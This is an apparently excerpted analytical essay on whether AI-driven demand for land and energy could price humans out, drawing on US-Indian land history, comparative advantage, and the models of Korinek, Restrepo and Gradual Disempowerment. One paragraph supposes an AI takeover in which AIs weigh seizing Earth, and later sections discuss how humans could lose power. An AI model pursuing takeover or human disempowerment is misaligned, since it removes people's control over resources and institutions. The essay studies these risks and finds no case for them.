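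Soldiers could also gain from war. Anderson and McChesney, quoted in Consortium News, write that a standing army creates a class of professionals "whose personal welfare increases with warfare", even if the population as a whole loses. The journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, says that settlers became skilled at lobbying Washington to seize land for them, and that officers like Custer needed battles to win promotion.

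The timing of the shift from treaties to battles fits the model. According to Tierney, the shift came after 1840, in the decade when the Mexican War created a standing army, and battles rose sharply after the Civil War expanded that army. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, reports that Anderson, in a regression for a later book, attributed almost 11 additional battles a year to the Mexican War and about 25 to the Civil War.

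This evidence is weaker than it looks because much else changed in the same decades. Railways and settlers were arriving on the Plains. Regan notes in The American Conservative that tribes there were more nomadic and their land rights less clear, which made bargaining harder. Any of these changes could explain a jump in battles after each war. The comparison with treaties is also skewed after 1871, when Congress stopped making them.

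Treaties are a poor measure of peaceful trade. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992) concludes that the government used its military strength to push down the prices it paid for Indian land. An Independent Institute review of Anderson's book objects that he concentrates on institutions and gives too little attention to outright taking.

The removal of the Cherokee in the 1830s, before the Mexican War, is a problem for the part of the theory about the standing army. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, cite an estimate that the budgetary cost alone came to 3% of American GDP in 1830. The country was evidently willing to remove a tribe at great expense without the large permanent army it had later. But the case fits the broader argument about who pays, because settlers in the Southeast got the land while the whole country shared the cost.

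Candela and Geloso's main case also supports that argument. They study the Mi'kmaq and the Acadians, a group of French settlers, around the Bay of Fundy in what is now Atlantic Canada. Both groups made decisions by consensus, so a few people who stood to gain from a fight couldn't easily start one at everyone else's expense. The two groups mostly cooperated and traded. In 1755 the colony of Massachusetts pushed for the Acadians' deportation, and the British government paid for it despite having explicitly disapproved. The British later set up reservations for the Mi'kmaq and gradually shrank them at the request of local settlers.

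Candela and Geloso also note that Canada had fewer and milder conflicts than the United States between 1776 and 1867, when London both made most of the policy and paid for the troops. But Britain was also cautious because it wanted Indian allies on the frontier. Together, these cases are decent evidence that people take land more readily when others bear the cost, but they don't establish that the standing army was the main reason Americans turned from treaties to war.

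After an AI takeover, people could put up so little resistance that an AI would need little force to take Earth. Taking it could still harm other AIs that preferred to keep Earth as it was. Suppose a million AIs each value a living Earth at 1 unit, and one of them could gain 1,000 units by taking it. The others would together lose almost a million units, but none would spend 50 units to stop it alone, because each has only 1 at stake. They would need a shared rule and a way to enforce it before the first AI claimed Earth.

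## How rising prices could displace humans who keep their property

People could lose the use of land, energy and water without an AI takeover or any lawbreaking if firms running AI outbid them. Purchase money is part of K, the cost of taking an enclave. As long as courts protect owners, K is whatever price the owner will accept, so someone who owns land and never sells it can stay. But anyone who rents a home and buys food has to keep matching what the firms would pay for the same land and power, and most people would have to do that out of their wages.

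### Why gains from trade don't guarantee a living

Economists who expect human work to keep its value often cite comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade if each specializes in the work for which it gives up the least, even if one is better at everything.

Suppose Mira, a repairer, can trade with the owner of a machine that outperforms her at both of the jobs she knows:

| | Repairs per hour | Translations per hour | What one repair costs |
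|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 2 | 1 | Half a translation |
| Machine | 12 | 60 | 5 translations |

Mira and the machine's owner both gain if they trade one repair for two translations. An hour of repairs gets Mira four translations, when she could have produced only one herself. The machine's owner gets two repairs by giving up four translations instead of ten.

But the owner will never trade more than five translations for a repair, because the machine can do the repair by giving up five. If Mira does 16 repairs in an eight-hour day, she can earn at most 80 translations.

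Suppose Mira rents a plot of land to grow her food, and a second machine would fit on the same plot. Running around the clock, it would produce 1,440 translations a day. Even if building and powering the machine took nine-tenths of that, its owner could offer 144 a day in rent, while Mira can offer at most 80. She still gains from every repair she sells, but she can't afford the land she uses to grow her food.

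Yudkowsky objects in the MIRI essay that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, whereas it isn't always profitable to pay for a horse's hay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* applies the point to jobs, arguing that no economic law ensures there will be as many jobs as people who want one, or that the jobs will pay above some threshold.

### Noah Smith's case and his caveat

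The economist Noah Smith made the best-known optimistic argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), which he reposted on Noahpinion with clarifications in 2026. He was answering technologists who feel certain that their work will put many people out of a job. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task.

Smith's argument depends on compute, the computing power that AI runs on. In his example, some compute could do $1,000 worth of doctoring in an hour, while a human doctor would do $200 worth. But the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for doctoring would mean giving up $1,000. The human doctor therefore keeps the job, despite producing a fifth as much value as the AI would.

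Some readers replied that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith answered that a richer society will find more uses for AI, so AI's opportunity cost will keep rising "without limit" and people will keep the less valuable tasks.

Smith says his argument holds only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Compute is such a limit because people don't need it, but both people and AI use energy and land. If AI's owners can turn more energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or even food. Smith points out that horses disappeared because urban land for stables and people's time became too valuable to use on them, even though calories got cheaper.

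He also gives two examples of markets moving local resources to distant buyers. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for sale probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

Smith thinks governments would step in before AI starved anyone, and that they might not need to. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of compute. This is a good reason to expect wages to survive for some time, but not forever. In Binder's calculations for a fully automated economy, making chips and robots ten times as expensive barely slowed growth. In the 2026 introduction on Noahpinion, Smith says the economic danger is that AI will take too much land and energy. He supports some legal limit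 on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

### If only compute is scarce

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages once AI can do all economically valuable work and compute keeps growing. He separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy can't grow without, from work it could grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. Producing energy and feeding people are probably bottlenecks.

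In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. Any of this work that only people did would hold back the rest of the economy, because the number of people is fixed. This is consistent with comparative advantage, since even in Ricardo's original two-country example, only one country has to specialise. AI in the model is like a country large enough to make both goods and set their relative price.

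People can still earn wages, up to the value of the compute needed to replace them. Restrepo finds that these wages are higher on average than before such AI existed. But the real price of compute levels off, so wages stop rising. This contradicts Smith's expectation that AI's opportunity cost will rise without limit.

Labour's share of income also falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that total compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Even at 10¹⁸ operations a second each, the brains of 8 billion people would amount to less than one part in 10²⁶ of that total.

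A constant wage would be fine if food cost the same too, but Restrepo's model has no separate market for land, so it leaves out one reason food prices might rise. If everyone else's income grows a millionfold and they spend some of it bidding for land, a worker on a constant wage can rent less and less of it.

### Korinek's model

The economist Anton Korinek adds the missing ingredient. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats humans and machines as two kinds of agent that supply labour and use up output to maintain themselves and multiply. Total output is

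Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

where Lₕ and Lₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, Aₕ and Aₘ measure how productive each is, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. All output goes to either humans or machines.

A simple version shows how people can lose. Suppose a machine does exactly the same work as a person, as Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, assume in a related model. Let L be humans and machines together, and let

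Y = L^0.7 × T^0.3

In a competitive market, each worker and each plot of land earns what one more of them would add to output. The wage w and the rent r are then

w = 0.7 × (T/L)^0.3

r = 0.3 × (L/T)^0.7

Start with 100 people, 100 plots and no machines, and suppose that each person needs a tenth of a plot to live:

| Machines | Total output | Wage | Rent of a plot | Rent of the tenth a person needs |
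|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 900 | 501 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 9,900 | 2,512 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 99,900 | 12,589 | 0.09 | 38 | 3.8 |

Each new machine shares the same 100 plots with everyone already working, which leaves less land per worker. Another worker then adds less to output, so the wage falls, and another plot would add more, so the rent rises. People can still live on their wages with 900 machines, but with 9,900 the wage covers less than a quarter of the rent they need to pay.

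Falling wages won't necessarily stop firms from building more machines. A machine is worth building as long as it earns more than its upkeep, including wear and interest. If upkeep is 0.18, firms keep adding machines until the wage falls to 0.18, which is already below what a person needs to subsist. Technology also keeps reducing the upkeep. Korinek and Stiglitz note that computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, while the human body's needs have hardly changed. In this example, halving a machine's upkeep allows about ten times as many machines, which halves the wage again and multiplies the rent by five.

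Technological progress that raises all productivity equally wouldn't make land more affordable for workers. An invention that made everything ten times as productive would multiply both wages and rents by ten, so a day's work would rent as much land as before. Growing the same food on less land would help, as would moving the machines somewhere people don't need.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that machines would at first mostly bid for things like silicon, which people hardly use, and everyone would enjoy cheaper goods. Competition for land and energy would come later. The human population could then fall even without starvation, because people might choose to have fewer children if they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for them.

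The model depends on some input being in fixed supply. If firms can reproduce every input, Korinek and Stiglitz find that wages may not fall, although labor's share of income would still shrink. Energy is far from fixed at present, since people use only about 0.01% as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. (Korinek and Stiglitz say about 0.1%, which is roughly ten times too high.) Land is closer to fixed, at least until industry moves into space.

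Demand matters too. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, a single-author paper drafted with extensive AI help, models consumers who divide their money between automated goods, a fixed good such as land, and everything else. Total spending on the fixed good is

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

where M is the economy's total supply of other resources, qX is the part that goes on automated goods, and β/γ measures how much people value the fixed good relative to everything else. Suppose M is 100 and β/γ is 1. If spending on automated goods drops from 40 to 10 because they get cheaper, spending on land rises from 60 to 90. If people instead buy so much more that they spend 60 on automated goods, spending on land falls to 40.

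Cheap automation doesn't always raise rents in Song's model, but the automated sector in that model uses no land. In Korinek's model, machines need land, which makes higher rents much harder to avoid.

### Barnett's odds and the replies

In a January 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He reasons much as in the table above, treating AI as a huge increase in the supply of labour. He thinks new technology could raise wages for a while, but expects it to reach its limits eventually.

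The equations show how wages could collapse, but the probabilities are Barnett's own judgement of whether and when they will. His forecast covers only wages, and he thinks people could still live comfortably on investments, government support or charity.

A machine that needs an operator makes the operator's time more valuable, but one that runs itself competes with the operator. The reply that AI is capital, like the looms and trains that raised wages during the industrial era, therefore depends on whether AI still needs people. Critics also cite licensed professions and customers who prefer dealing with a person, which are good reasons to doubt a sudden collapse in wages and make Barnett's 20-year figure harder to accept than his 100-year one. Restrepo's model is a more serious challenge because its wages never collapse, even after AI can do everything, though this is partly because it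 leaves out land.

Building more machinery might not help workers either. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence that gets more output from every machine than people do would outbid them for the machines. Workers would then earn only what they could without machines, even if the total stock of machinery was growing rapidly.

A commenter on that post objects that the Amish and the Inuit already live better than this. People could set up enclaves with their own economies and leave the AI economy alone. That could work, but a farming community like the Amish needs land, and in an economy like Korinek's it would have to already own that land or buy it at the new price.

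### People who own land or shares

The main counterargument is that landowners receive all this rent. In Korinek's model, as set up above, a person who owned one plot would earn 1.0 a year in wages and rent at the start and about 38 at the end. Even someone who owned only the tenth of a plot they needed could keep living on it, however expensive land became. Shareholders could do well too, since the machines' earnings go to their owners.

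Korinek and Stiglitz argue that this makes the losers easy to compensate. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so a government could tax the extra rent without discouraging production. In the example, the land that 100 people need costs 10% of all rents, or 3% of total output, at every stage. An economy that can support 99,900 machines can easily feed those 100 people, so if they went hungry, the cause would be who owned what rather than an overall shortage.

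Korinek finds something similar when he compares how many humans and machines an economy can sustain. Each unproductive machine takes resources that could have supported a person. If machines are productive enough, the economy can sustain more people than it could without them, but people benefit only if they can obtain some of the output.

Owners may also hold the wrong assets. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares people who expect to live off AI firms with Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost its dominance. The new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and new firms that were hard to invest in early made much of it. Similarly, an index fund bought today would hold today's large companies and might miss the ones that matter after AI takes over most work.

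One commenter says that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, while others answer that revolutions and land reform wiped out most of the class. Whichever is right, an aristocrat could lose influence without losing the means to live. One whose share of national wealth fell from a thousandth to a millionth could still eat well. The comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that shareholders would control an AI economy, but weaker reason to doubt that they would survive in it.

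People who own neither land nor shares would have no such protection. They include many tenants, and children whose parents have nothing to leave them. Countries could also be in trouble if AI firms didn't want their land and their citizens owned few shares in those firms. Their governments would have little rent to tax at home and no power to tax rent in other countries.

### How owners could still lose what they have

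The simplest way to lose land is to sell it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to be tempted, both because AIs could earn more from the land and so would offer more for it, and because people may be less patient than AIs. If the number of machines in the example doubled every year, as Binder's growth estimates would allow, rents would rise about 62% a year. If land prices kept pace, a seller who held the cash for ten years could buy back less than 1% of the land.

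Korinek and Stiglitz suggest barring people from selling some of what they own to AIs, which would create "a type of human 'reservation' in an AI-dominated world". People could go on using their land without paying its new price. Energy is used up, so Korinek and Stiglitz propose giving people a permanent right to a certain amount each year, or an income that rises with energy prices. Congress's ban on selling allotments restricted owners in much the same way until officials began lifting it early.

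Taxes can force owners to sell even if they want to stay. In the last row of the table, a person farming one plot alone would produce 1 unit a year, while the plot's rental value would be 38. A 5% tax on that value would come to 1.9, nearly twice the harvest. The farmer would have to rent part of the plot to a machine owner or give it up, much as Indian families lost allotments when they couldn't pay property tax. A tax on land rents could therefore save people without land but drive out people who live simply on their own land. Paying the proceeds back to everyone equally would help both groups, as long as the government kept doing it.

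Governments can also compel owners to sell, as the United States did for the Garrison Dam. The usual protection is that the people affected can vote, sue or make trouble. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken that protection even if no AI plans to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have always needed people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gave governments reasons to educate citizens and extend political rights to them. If AI firms pay most of the taxes and machines do the policing, a government can ignore its citizens at much less risk. They compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to the public because they don't depend on taxing it.

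Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that redistribution would be a stable fix. A government that paid everyone an income from AI profits would solve the immediate problem, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Businesses could use their growing wealth to influence the law. People might remain comfortable for a long time while losing any say over what the economy produced. They draw a partial parallel with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but still have little influence in the states around them.

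In the worse version, people would lose access to necessities. AIs could outbid them for land and energy, and producers might gradually stop making resource-intensive goods for customers with so little to spend. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing all this.

The paper describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate its likelihood or timing. Norway also makes the oil comparison less bleak. It stayed a democracy after it found oil and has saved much of the money for its citizens, though it already had strong institutions. This suggests that governments should settle people's rights to land and AI income while they still need people's work. But those rights may not last even if they are written down, as the tribes' treaties were.

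### What data centres have done so far

Data centres already compete with households for electricity. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3%. These totals include ordinary computing as well as AI. The share is higher in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated it at 4.4% for 2023 and projected between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

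The clearest effect on prices is in PJM, the power market that covers all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants to be available at times of peak demand, and electricity customers cover these payments whether or not they use AI. The payments rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the following year. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the second year's total to existing and expected data centres.

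Growth in electricity demand doesn't always raise bills, though. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states with faster growth in electricity use between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in retail prices. The grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. The study period ended before PJM's large increase took effect, and the pattern may not last if utilities have to build expensive new plants and lines.

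Data centres use little water by national standards. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, mostly for cooling. The US Geological Survey estimated that the country withdrew 322 billion gallons a day in 2015, so a year of direct use by data centres equals less than an hour and a half of national withdrawals. The power plants that supply the data centres consumed about twelve times as much water as they did. A single site can still strain a dry town's supply.

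Farmland is under even less pressure overall. The 2022 Census of Agriculture counted 880 million acres of it in the United States. Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, one of the largest under construction, covers about 2,250 acres, much of it former farmland. A thousand sites that size would take up about a quarter of 1% of the country's farmland, but at the 2 gigawatts Meta originally planned for the site, they would need more power than every plant in the country combined can generate.

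So far the pressure is mainly on power, and mainly in places where the grid can't grow as fast as demand. This is a poor test of Korinek's model, because utilities can build more power plants, whereas the fixed factor in his model never grows. Data centres also use far less power than the argument about Earth involves. They averaged about 47 gigawatts worldwide in 2024, and that would have to grow nearly 400,000-fold, or double more than 18 times, before their heat alone warmed Earth by 10 K.
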